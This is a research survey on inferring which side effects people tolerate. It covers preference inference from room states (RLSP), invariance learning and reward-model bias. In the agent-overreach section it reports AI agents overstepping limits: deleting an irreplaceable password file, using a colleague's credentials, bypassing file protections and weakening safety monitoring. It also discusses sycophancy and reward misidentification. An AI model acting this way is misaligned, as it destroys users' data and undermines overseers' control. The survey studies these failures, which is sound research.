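Surveys could suggest better starting assumptions. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, analysed 180 responses about household robots and 180 about self-driving cars. About 77 per cent of respondents would tolerate side effects from a household robot, such as water sprayed on the wall while it cleaned the floor. About 88 per cent would tolerate a self-driving car that gave a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57 per cent would tolerate one that braked hard at stop signs.

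Even the higher figures would be a poor substitute for asking, because a robot that assumed everyone would accept its side effects would be wrong in nearly a quarter of households. People who tolerate a side effect may also still care about it. In the household survey, 34 per cent said that their trust might suffer if the side effects continued, and 74 per cent were willing to put down a protective sheet, which they would have no reason to do if they did not care about the wall.

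### What current agents change without asking

Users leave much unsaid, so current AI agents have to work out for themselves what is off limits. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) calls an instruction underspecified if it leaves the right operation, object or scope unstated, and notes that agents from several companies have taken irreversible actions on live systems. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

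*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents go beyond what users asked for in harmless requests. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

The researchers also wrote 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in whether the request included a statement of what the agent was allowed to do. Removing the statement raised the share of runs with an unauthorised action from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and from 0 to 17.1 per cent for GLM-4.6. The effect may be much smaller in general, since it was only 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6 in a larger and more varied set of scenarios.

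The software around the model made a larger difference. In the main set of 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions in 27.7 per cent of runs in Claude Code but 1.1 per cent in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the other products, although its figures leave out runs that timed out. Requiring an agent to stop and ask can therefore prevent many of these actions without retraining the model.

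More recent models still overreach, though usually not severely. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and had an AI model play the user from a chosen point on. They tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three scenarios, with 900 sessions in total. About seven in ten sessions received the lowest score for overreach on a scale from 1 to 10.

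The averages combine scenarios with very different results. When an agent's own password failed and a colleague's was available, it used the colleague's in 1 to 6 per cent of sessions, depending on the model. Agents were much more likely to overreach in some other situations. Kimi K3, for example, was about twice as likely as the next-highest model to treat a question such as "why is this slow?" as an instruction to change the code.

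*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports higher rates with a broader definition. Agents made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59 per cent of coding tasks, and edited unrelated files in up to 21.5 per cent of file-management tasks. On system tasks, they created unrequested test scripts or drafts in up to 79 per cent of runs. But these figures count unrequested changes whether or not users would mind them. A spare test script is often harmless, so the rates are weak evidence of how often users would object.

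Agents could reduce this uncertainty by asking, but they ask less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models descriptions of proposed actions and had them choose whether to act, ask permission, ask for information or refuse. The models then received the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. All ten asked less often in the second setting, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 47.5 per cent of cases to 4.2 per cent. The cause is unclear, because in the second setting the models also had to come up with the action themselves and were not prompted to consider permission.

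The models did far better with explicit rules. When a written policy settled the matter, three of them chose correctly between acting and asking in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from unknown features, which agents often treat as free. Locked features can still cause trouble. When Lim and Neo added an explicit instruction not to bypass file protections, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 continued.

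People also disagree about when an agent should ask. Pochampally had three computer-science students label 156 scenarios, and they were unanimous on only 79. In 12 scenarios, the proposed action went beyond what the user had requested. The models judging these 12 almost always declined to act without checking, but most of the students would have let the agent go ahead in eight of them. A rule that locks every unrequested change would be safer than current practice but would also block some changes that users would allow.

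Asking helps only if the agent chooses good questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23 per cent of information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 12 per cent. No other model asked in more than 5 per cent. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which only 24 per cent concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53 per cent concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest concerned no requirement. Zhang and colleagues' robot avoids both kinds of wasted question, because it asks only about features that are still unknown and could change its plan.

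## Reading indifference from the state people leave the world in

A robot can answer some questions about side effects without interrupting anyone, by looking at the room it will work in. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually been living in a room before the robot arrives, so the room's condition already reflects what they want.

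In the paper's main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest route. If Alice didn't mind broken vases, she would probably have knocked this one over by now. It is intact, so she has presumably been walking around it. The room also has a carpet. Walking on it leaves no mark, so it looks the same whether or not Alice avoids it, and the robot learns nothing about her attitude to carpets.

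Jeon and colleagues describe a different carpet that could be informative. It offers a way to the goal alongside a paved path, but it is pristine. Feet would have left marks, so people must have been avoiding it. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, use effort to explain why only some states are evidence of preferences. Keeping a vase intact on a busy route takes effort, so an intact vase is evidence of a preference. Dust settles on the vase without anyone's help, so a dusty vase is no evidence that Alice likes dust.

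### Simulating the past

Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the robot sees only the final moment of the demonstration. The robot doesn't know what Alice did earlier, so it adds up the probabilities of everything she might have done:

P(room now | weights) = Σ P(past | weights), over all pasts that end in the room as it is now

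The probability of a past combines the probabilities of where Alice started, each action she took and how the world responded. RLSP makes the usual assumption that better choices are exponentially more likely.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room three times. Each time, she could walk around the vase, losing 1 point for the effort, or go straight through and break it. If she doesn't mind breaking it, she goes around 27 per cent of the time, and the vase has a 2 per cent chance of surviving all three trips. If she loses 5 points when it breaks, that chance is 95 per cent. An intact vase therefore favours a weight of −5 on breaking it over a weight of 0 by about 49 to 1. The room gives no evidence about the carpet's weight, because it ends up the same whether or not she stepped on the carpet. If she steps on it with probability p, the two possible pasts have probabilities p and 1 − p, which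 add up to 1 whatever she prefers.

RLSP doesn't test every possible set of weights. It starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly. In a world without chance events, the update is:

change in weights ∝ Σ P(past | room now, weights) × (features in that past − features expected under these weights)

For each past, the algorithm compares the features Alice would have encountered with those she would encounter on average if the current weights were right. It then averages the differences, giving more likely pasts more influence. Pasts that end with an intact vase contain fewer breakages than an indifferent Alice would cause, so the vase weight drops below zero. RLSP also starts from a prior, an initial belief about the weights, which is a bell curve centred on zero. This keeps a weight near zero unless the state of the room provides evidence for moving it.

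The inferred reward function describes what Alice wanted, which may not include the robot's new task. The robot therefore adds this function to the one in its instructions, with a factor that sets the balance between them.

### Which method passes which test

The researchers built five small grid worlds and compared RLSP with three alternatives. One robot followed its instructions literally. Another was penalised for changing any feature from its starting value, and a third for making situations harder to reach. They gave RLSP Alice's starting state in these tests.

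| Method | Vase | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Penalty on any departure | Passes | Fails | Fails | Only if the penalty is small | Fails | Passes |
| Penalty on lost options | Passes | Passes | Fails | Only if the penalty is small | Fails | Passes |
| RLSP | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

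The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. RLSP gives broken trains a negative weight and the train's position no weight. The penalty on any departure makes the robot break the train immediately, because that is the only way to stop the train from moving.

In the apple world, the robot has no instructions. The basket was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples, so RLSP infers that she wants apples picked, and the robot picks them.

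The battery world is the clearest case of permission. The train stops after ten steps without a new battery, and nobody replaces used batteries. Alice started with two, and one is left. The robot's instructions reward both a running train and standing at the purple door in the easy version, but only standing at the door in the hard version. Both penalties treat using the last battery as damage because the robot can't undo it, and in the hard version no reward for the train outweighs them. RLSP infers from the missing battery and the running train that Alice probably used a battery to power it, so the robot does the same.

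However, RLSP gives some weight to both a wish to keep the train running and a wish to get rid of batteries, because the two explain the state of the room almost equally well. It therefore doesn't exactly learn that Alice is indifferent to batteries. This does no harm in a world where the train is the only use for a battery, but in a house with a rubbish bin, the same weights could lead a robot to throw batteries away.

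### The far-away vase

In the last world, the vase is nowhere near Alice's route but lies directly on the robot's. RLSP gives broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot breaks the vase.

Suppose Alice would have lost 8 points by making a detour to reach this vase. Even if she didn't mind breaking it, it would have a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving three trips. Finding it intact therefore favours a weight of −5 over 0 by only 1.001 to 1, and by only 1.4 to 1 after 1,000 trips. The intact vase is evidence that Alice has no strong desire to break it, since she would have made the detour if she did, but it is almost no evidence about whether she would mind losing it.

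The train's position also gets a weight of zero, which is correct because the true reward function ignores it. But the evidence for it isn't much better. Alice couldn't steer the train, so its position would look the same whether or not she cared about it, unless she cared enough to stop the train by breaking it.

A full probability distribution would show which zeros are supported by evidence. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. Before looking at the room, the robot assigns each weight a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, which gives a 27 per cent chance that Alice minds a given outcome by more than 3 points. The last row concerns ten doors that Alice could have closed with no effort.

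| What the robot sees | Best single estimate | Chance that Alice minds by more than 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Intact vase on Alice's route | −3.9 | 80% |
| Intact vase far from her route | 0.0 | 31% |
| Carpet on which feet leave no mark | 0.0 | 27% |
| Ten doors, five of them open | 0.0 | Less than 0.01% |

Only the doors are evidence of indifference. If Alice had preferred them open or closed, most would be that way, assuming she noticed them. A robot that kept only the best estimates would treat the far-away vase the same as the doors, though the chance that Alice minds is more than 3,000 times as high for the vase.

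Shah and colleagues wrote an algorithm that approximates the full distribution by drawing many sets of weights, favouring those that explain the room well. In early tests, it was slower and noisier than RLSP, and they didn't pursue it. They also averaged its samples, which discards the information in the last column. They suggest that later work could use the full distribution to plan cautiously or decide what to ask Alice.

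A full distribution would still not separate the vase from the train's position, since the robot would be uncertain about both. If the robot protected every feature it was uncertain about, it would try to hold the train still, which it could do only by breaking the train. The distribution can therefore show which zeros lack evidence, but the robot needs another source, such as Alice's answer to a question, to learn which of them are mistakes.

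### When the robot doesn't know where Alice started

RLSP avoids the far-away vase when it has less information about the past. In repeat tests, the robot treated every starting point as equally likely. In some of the possible pasts, Alice started at the purple door, and her shortest route ran through the vase. The intact vase was then evidence that she had avoided it, so the robot went around it too.

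This result is fortunate, but the robot has not learned anything new about Alice. It protects the vase because it gives some probability to journeys that she never made. If it gave a 10 per cent chance to pasts in which she walked past the vase, as in the earlier example, the intact vase would favour −5 over 0 by about 1.1 to 1. That can be enough when a detour adds little time, but not when the direct route saves a lot. A vase on a high shelf would get no protection, because it is on nobody's route.

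With a known starting point, RLSP had given carpets a small positive weight because most routes to Alice's door crossed one. When the robot considered other starting points, that weight moved close to zero. But the penalty for breaking the ordinary vase also became weaker, because many of the new routes never went near it. The robot still passed all the tests.

A more reliable remedy would be to learn from people who take different routes. Shah and colleagues suggest separating Alice's task, such as reaching a door, from the conditions she wants to preserve along the way. People's tasks vary, but almost everyone wants to preserve many of the same conditions, so someone else's route could provide evidence that Alice's did not.

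The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting in the room. If she made ten trips past the vase on her route rather than three, the vase's survival favours −5 over 0 by about 420,000 to 1. In the researchers' tests, the robot was left unsure what Alice wanted when it assumed too short a period. When it assumed too long a period, it still learned what to avoid but was worse at inferring tasks, since two apples picked in 100 steps, for example, suggest that Alice hardly cares about apples.

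### Learning from several arrangements

The ten doors were informative because each was a separate chance to express a preference. Watching one person arrange the same space several times provides similar evidence. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, give the example of someone who puts the peanut butter on different shelves on different occasions but likes to keep it with the bread. This person seems to care about what is next to the jar, not which shelf it is on. A robot that saw only one arrangement could not tell which of the two mattered.

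Seventy-two people recruited online each arranged six sets of household objects in one setting, such as a pantry or a fridge. Several systems then predicted where each person would put the remaining objects in a partly filled space. The most accurate, ContextSortLM, uses a language model to list every acceptable place for an object, based on five earlier arrangements and the current one. It matched the person's choice for 59 per cent of objects. A system that learned from one earlier arrangement scored 44 per cent. *ConSOR* (2023), which uses only the current arrangement, as RLSP does, scored 37 per cent in familiar settings and 31 per cent in unfamiliar kinds of setting. It probably scored lower partly because it doesn't use a large language model.

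These scores count any difference from the person's own arrangement as an error, but people may not mind every difference. When 108 other people judged the predictions, they tolerated most variations. They objected mainly to irrelevant objects in places that were easy to reach or had a particular purpose, such as a vegetable drawer. The judges were guessing at someone else's taste, so their answers are only indirect evidence of what the owners would have accepted.

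Arrangements can also mislead a robot about what people want. ContextSortLM sometimes learned from accidents, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) explains where people put things with four considerations, including practicality and habitual convenience. Someone may leave a coat on a chair every evening because the chair is by the door, and may be glad if a robot hangs it up.

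AI agents that work on phones and computers can look for similar traces. In one of Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's examples, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space, but doesn't mention keeping active projects and files with no backup. The agent can check for backups, or for files marked as favourites. Marking a file takes a little effort, so a mark is good evidence that the user wants to keep it. A missing mark is much weaker evidence that the user doesn't want the file, because most people never mark most of the files they need.

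### What remains unrealistic

RLSP works through every possible past, which is feasible only in a tiny world. It also needs a hand-written list of features and an exact model of how the world changes. David Lindner and colleagues relaxed these requirements in 2021 with a system that learns its own features using a neural network. The system also learns to estimate from the present state what the person must have done just before, and it repeats this step by step into the past. They tested it on bodies in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. It could learn to reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of a body performing it.

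This removes the main obstacle to using the idea outside grid worlds. But a snapshot of a body in motion contains a lot of information about what the body is doing, and recovering a skill is a different problem from learning which side effects a person would mind. Learned features also add a risk. If the network represents a cracked vase and an intact one in the same way, the system cannot learn that Alice prefers the intact one.

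A robot with an inaccurate model of the world can infer preferences that nobody has. If it doesn't know that dust settles by itself, it might conclude that Alice put it there. RLSP also assumes that Alice had finished what she was doing when the robot arrived. If the robot arrives the day before she moves house, it may infer that she likes a living room full of boxes. Real homes also usually have several occupants, and one person's mess may be on the floor despite another's objections.

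Some preferences leave no trace because people did nothing to satisfy them. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. Everyone wants it there, but people didn't put it there, so RLSP would not infer that anyone cares about it.

The state of a room is least reliable as evidence about the chores people want a robot to do. If Alice's floor is dirty, RLSP may infer that she doesn't mind dirt, though she may have been too busy to clean, and may have bought the robot for that reason. The reward based on her instructions would then favour cleaning, while the inferred reward would favour leaving the floor alone. Shah and colleagues added the two rewards together in their experiments, but they would prefer the robot to point out the conflict and ask Alice what she wants.

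## Invariance learning and what it can identify

A designer who knows that the overseer doesn't care about the carpet can set its weight to zero in a weighted sum, but needs another way to make a neural network ignore it. A designer who doesn't know this might hope to identify the irrelevant features from the data alone. Machine-learning researchers have worked on both problems, mostly with models that predict a label from a text or an image. The same methods apply to a reward model, which predicts ratings.

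### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave the goal a precise definition. A model f predicts a label Y from an input X, and Z is a feature that should not influence the prediction. X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z, with all else fixed. The model is counterfactually invariant to Z if

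f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

For example, a program that judges whether a restaurant review is favourable should give the same answer for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food".

The definition also covers the effects of Z. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. If Z is the reviewer's enthusiasm, an invariant model has to ignore the extra detail too, even though detail predicts helpfulness everywhere. A designer who wants the model to use that detail must define Z more narrowly, perhaps as the choice of adjectives.

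The direct way to train such a model is to make altered copies of the training examples. A program changes Z in each copy, then either adds the copy to the data with its original label or penalises the model when its scores for the two versions differ, as in *Masked IRL*. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes training on altered copies as removing features, since a network that sees the same photograph cropped, flipped and recoloured learns to disregard those changes. As with swapped features, copies that change only Z are hard to make for text.

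### A test that depends on cause and effect

A designer without altered copies can look for signs of invariance in ordinary data if Z is recorded for each example. Veitch and colleagues show that the right test depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

Suppose a model predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review, and should ignore the film's genre. The reviewer forms an opinion and then writes, so the label causes the text. If 80 per cent of the comedies and 40 per cent of the horror films got favourable reviews, a perfect model that ignores genre will still give the comedies higher scores on average. The fair comparison is among reviews with the same rating, so favourable reviews of comedies should get the same spread of scores as favourable reviews of horror films.

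Suppose a model predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful, and should ignore whether the review is positive. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. Positive reviews may get more votes only because book buyers both write more positive reviews and vote reviews helpful more readily. In an invented example, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews are detailed. Readers vote helpful 90 per cent of the detailed positive reviews and 60 per cent of the brief ones. For negative reviews, the figures are 60 and 20 per cent.

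Here the designer should compare all positive reviews with all negative ones, because a model that scores only detail gives both groups the same distribution of scores. If the designer compared only the helpful reviews, the model would seem to favour negative reviews even though it ignores sentiment, because 75 per cent of the helpful negative reviews are detailed and only 60 per cent of the helpful positive ones are.

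In symbols, where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and the bar means "among examples with the same", the two tests are:

Label causes text: f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

Text causes label: f(X) ⊥ Z

An overseer reads an answer before rating it, so reward models normally need the second test. If the developers chose which examples to keep partly by their ratings, the models may need the first test instead, even though the answer still causes the rating.

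A model can pass the right test without being invariant. If changing Z raised half of its scores and lowered the other half, the overall spread might stay the same even though every score changed.

### Penalising dependence

A designer can turn either test into a training penalty. Veitch and colleagues measure the difference between two groups of scores by their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD(P, Q) = max over h of |average of h under P − average of h under Q|

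Here h can be any function from a fixed family of smooth ones. Comparing plain averages would not be enough. If one group's scores are all 0.5 and the other's are half 0 and half 1, both average 0.5, but the squared distance from 0.5 averages 0 in the first group and 0.25 in the second. When the text causes the label, the training loss is

prediction loss + λ × MMD(scores when Z = 0, scores when Z = 1)

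When the label causes the text, the program calculates the MMD separately for each value of the label and adds the results.

The researchers tested both penalties on Amazon reviews, after planting a meaningless signal in some of them by changing words such as "the" to "thexxxxx". The model had to predict the reviewer's score, so the label (the score) caused the text. With the penalty that matched this causal direction, changing the planted words altered the predicted label in 1.4 per cent of cases. The best figure for the other penalty was 2.8 per cent, and it reduced sensitivity to the planted words only by making the model much less accurate. In a second experiment, where the product's category influenced the text, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty. A designer who gets the direction of causation wrong can therefore strengthen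 the dependence they meant to remove.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Altered copies and dependence penalties both require someone to name the feature to ignore. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this requirement in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Their example is a network that tells cows from camels. Most of its training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so it may mistake a cow on a beach for a camel. If the photographs come from two countries, and 80 per cent of cows stand on grass in one and 90 per cent in the other, then the link between cows and grass varies with the country, while the link between cows and their shape does not.

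Each source of data is called an environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation of the input, Φ, for which a single predictor, w, is the best possible one in every environment:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being a best predictor from Φ in every environment e

R_e is the average error in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ first and then w.

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) analyze a small example with two yes-or-no features. If we relabel the features as an answer's correctness and length, their numbers could describe a reward model that predicts whether overseers will rate the answer good (+1) or bad (−1). Correctness "matches" a rating when a correct answer is rated good or an incorrect one bad, and length matches when a long answer is rated good or a short one bad.

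| Environment | Correctness matches the rating | Length matches the rating |
|---|---|---|
| First group of overseers | 75% | 90% |
| Second group of overseers | 75% | 80% |
| New group, not in the training data | 75% | 10% |

Ordinary training pools the first two groups and minimises the total error. The resulting model predicts 0.31 for a long, incorrect answer and −0.31 for a short, correct one, so its prediction follows length when length and correctness conflict. It gets 85 per cent of ratings right in training and 10 per cent with the new group.

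IRM checks whether one rule is best for both groups. For a long answer, the best prediction from length alone is 0.8 in the first group (0.9 − 0.1) and 0.6 in the second, so no single rule based on length is best in both. For a correct answer, the best prediction from correctness alone is 0.5 in both. IRM therefore keeps correctness and drops length, and its model is right 75 per cent of the time in every group, including the new one.

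Arjovsky and colleagues used the same percentages in an experiment on handwritten digits, with colour in place of length. When the link between colour and label reversed, the model trained with IRM was 66.9 per cent accurate and the model trained in the ordinary way was 17.1 per cent accurate. A model given the images without colour was 73.0 per cent accurate.

The exact problem is very hard to solve for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues used an approximation:

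minimise Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

Here Φ produces the prediction itself, and w multiplies it. If multiplying every prediction by, say, 1.1 would reduce the error in some environment, the predictor was not the best one for that environment and incurs a penalty.

### The record since 2019

Kamath and colleagues later showed that the approximation can do worse than ordinary training, because a predictor can be correctly scaled in every environment and still rely on an unstable feature. In their example, correctness matches the rating 90 per cent of the time, while length matches it 80 and 75 per cent of the time in the two training groups but only 10 per cent in the new group. The average loss in the new group is 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for a strict version of the approximation.

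Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that even the exact method needs highly varied data. In their linear model, IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features, so 50 unstable dimensions would require at least 51 environments. In the non-linear case, they constructed a predictor that nearly satisfies the penalised objective and looks almost perfect in training, but behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor on data unlike any of the training environments. If the unstable correlations reverse, it gets nearly everything wrong. This is discouraging for reward models because a developer may have only a few distinct groups of overseers, while texts can vary in thousands of ways.

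Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already compared nine training methods, including IRM, on seven image datasets. They trained 45,900 networks, with the same amount of tuning for each method. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point in average accuracy. On the coloured digits, IRM scored 51.8 per cent and ordinary training 52.0 when they chose the settings using data from the training environments. When they used data from the test environment instead, the scores were 70.2 and 58.5. IRM's advantage therefore depended on choosing settings with data from the test environment, which the method is supposed to do without.

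Researchers have since proposed many successors. One family aligns the gradients of different environments, so that each environment would push the model in a similar direction during training. *Moment Alignment* (2025) notes, however, that aligned gradients do not guarantee a small error in a new environment.

The results in 2026 are still mixed. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine inputs such as video and sound. The best specialised method beat ordinary training by 8 points at diagnosing motor faults, but by only 1 point at judging sentiment. One of the strongest methods for recognising actions came last at diagnosing motor faults. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no training objective that did significantly better overall than the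 ordinary one at recognising what people are doing from their phones' motion sensors. These comparisons cover many approaches besides IRM, so they are evidence about how hard the problem is in general.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why ordinary training so often outperforms invariance learning. The available environments are usually not enough to identify which features are stable, and a model restricted to stable features may predict poorly in the environment where people want to use it.

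Kostin and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result for linear models. Suppose a researcher has a shortlist of feature sets that might be stable, plenty of training data, and a few labelled examples from the new environment. If the new environment is not too different, those examples are enough to exploit the best candidate when its error is lower than the others' by more than roughly log(number of candidates) / (number of labelled examples). No method can do this reliably when the gap is smaller. They have in mind a shortlist based on causal knowledge, but an overseer could supply a similar one by saying which features might be irrelevant.

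### Stable features and endorsed features

Even a perfect version of IRM might keep correlations that a reward model's designer needs to remove. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if they do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past, but an overseer may object to a completely reliable correlation. For example, if everyone gives higher ratings to answers in a confident tone, the tone helps cause the ratings, but few people would accept it as a reason to rate an answer higher.

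The next table adds two invented features to the earlier example, with engineers and beginners as the two groups of overseers.

| Feature of an answer | Matches engineers' ratings | Matches beginners' ratings | Should it count, according to the overseers? | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75% | 75% | Yes | Keeps it |
| Confident tone | 75% | 75% | No | Keeps it |
| Length | 90% | 80% | No | Drops it |
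| Technical vocabulary | 90% | 30% | Yes, but the groups want opposite things | Drops it |

IRM rightly keeps correctness and drops length. It also keeps the confident tone because both groups have the same bias towards it, and adding more groups would not help if they all shared that bias. It drops technical vocabulary because the groups disagree about it, but the disagreement reflects genuine preferences, so both groups would get worse answers. Training a separate reward model for each group would preserve the preferences about vocabulary, but it would also preserve each group's bias towards length.

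Sometimes the purpose is to remove a difference between groups. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest making decisions fairer by using groups of people as environments, so that the best way to treat people with similar relevant characteristics is the same in every group. Whether a difference is a bias to remove or a preference to respect depends on what people value, which the percentages don't show. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave the analyst to judge which associations are spurious.

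Indifference signals can provide the missing information. If an overseer calls a tie between a confident answer and a hesitant one with the same content, the tie is evidence that tone should not count. But an overseer with a strong bias toward one tone will not call a tie, because the bias affects this comparison too. The developer would then have to ask directly whether tone should count. If the overseer says no, the developer can enforce that answer with altered copies or a dependence penalty.

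### What unlimited data would leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which differences between reward functions would remain unresolved even with unlimited data. They assume that people behave exactly as the learning method expects.

Comparisons can settle nearly everything if they follow the Bradley-Terry model and cover every possible fragment of behaviour, including single steps. The only rewards left open are those for steps that can never happen. If overseers compare only complete runs from the start of a task, two ambiguities remain. One concerns steps that no run can reach. The other is called potential shaping, which adds the following amount to the reward for each step:

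γ × b(next situation) − b(present situation)

Here b assigns a number to each situation and gives every starting point the same number, and γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Suppose b is 10 for standing in the doorway and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. A robot that enters the doorway on its first step gains 9. If it leaves on the second step, it loses 10, which the delay reduces to 9, so the total is unchanged. You cannot detect the addition by comparing complete runs, but it is harmless because the same behaviour is still best.

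Under the Bradley-Terry model, we can infer the size of the reward gap between two options from how often overseers choose the worse one. If overseers never made mistakes, we could learn only which option is better, because doubling every reward would not change their choices.

Demonstrations leave a further ambiguity when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a person tends to avoid squeezing past a vase that would break half the time, and the demonstrations imply an average reward of −5 for squeezing past. The person might lose 10 points if the vase breaks and nothing if it survives, but the demonstrations fit equally well if the person loses 10 points when it survives and nothing when it breaks. A robot in the same room would behave identically under both reward functions. In a room with a thick carpet, where the vase would break only one time in ten, the average reward for squeezing past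 would be −1 under the first and −9 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the chances differ between the old environment and the new one, the learned function's average rewards could take any value. An overseer could resolve the ambiguity by comparing a clip in which the vase breaks with one in which it survives.

A tie is a comparison, so it can't settle anything that unlimited comparisons would leave open. Unlimited comparisons also wouldn't remove a bias that all overseers share. The theorems assume that people's choices come from their true reward function, so if every overseer favours a confident tone, we would conclude with complete certainty that their true reward function rewards it.

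### Reward misidentification

Learned reward functions go wrong well before these theoretical limits. Tien and colleagues call it "reward misidentification" when a reward function predicts unseen comparisons well but produces bad behaviour when a system maximises it, as with the spinning arm. In their most difficult task, a robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The reward model predicted 92.8 per cent of unseen comparisons correctly, but the robot trained on it succeeded only 1.3 per cent of the time, against 97.0 per cent for a robot trained on the true reward. The learned function scored the failing robot higher than the successful one, so the fault lay in the function, not the robot's training.

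Irrelevant features were a major cause. In the reaching task, performance fell almost linearly as the researchers left more of them in. When the simulated overseers made errors, some reward models that were 99.5 per cent accurate on unseen comparisons led to worse behaviour than models that were 98.5 per cent accurate and had learned from less data.

Tien and colleagues therefore suggest asking people which features are spurious. Their results show two limits to how much the answers could help. In the feeding task, removing the irrelevant features did not help, because the reward model's main mistake was about the position of the spoon, which is relevant. Removing a relevant feature did harm. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot's success rate fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent, because the robot learned to bring the spoon to the patient's mouth without keeping the food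 on it. The reward model needed this information but the robot did not, since a robot that could not observe the food still succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time when trained on the true reward.

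## Training reward models to ignore irrelevant attributes

Tien and colleagues could remove irrelevant inputs from their simulated arm, which helped it, because each input was a separate number. A chatbot's reward model reads a whole text, and developers can't remove the text's length while keeping the rest. To make the model ignore length, they have to change its training data, its training objective or its finished weights. They also have to decide which attributes are irrelevant, and the methods differ most in how they do this.

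### Length, formatting and agreement

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same question, in which a person or an AI model has labelled the preferred one. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used a collection of 700,000 such pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one about 60 per cent of the time. A program that only counted words and always chose the longer answer would therefore match about 60 per cent of the labels.

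Formatting can mislead a reward model in the same way. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the fastest way to become an electrician in the United States. The preferred answer briefly recommends an apprenticeship and a licensing exam. The rejected answer suggests a degree in electrical engineering, among much else, but uses numbered lists. A reward model that has learned to favour formatting might choose the rejected answer.

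Agreement with the user is another such attribute. AI researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them regardless of the truth. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that the people who label answers may unintentionally favour the ones that flatter them.

Using a reward model to choose answers magnifies its preferences. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a chatbot wrote 64 answers to each question and a reward model picked the highest-scoring one. The selected answers averaged 2,992 characters with an ordinary reward model and 1,770 with a corrected one.

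Reward models are still swayed by style. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which people's choices conflicted with stylistic cues. On average, the models picked the answer people preferred 33 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

However, length is sometimes relevant to quality. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), scores rise with length when the extra words add information, then level off beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or parts of words). Removing every link between length and score would therefore also remove some useful information.

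### Penalties for attributes named in advance

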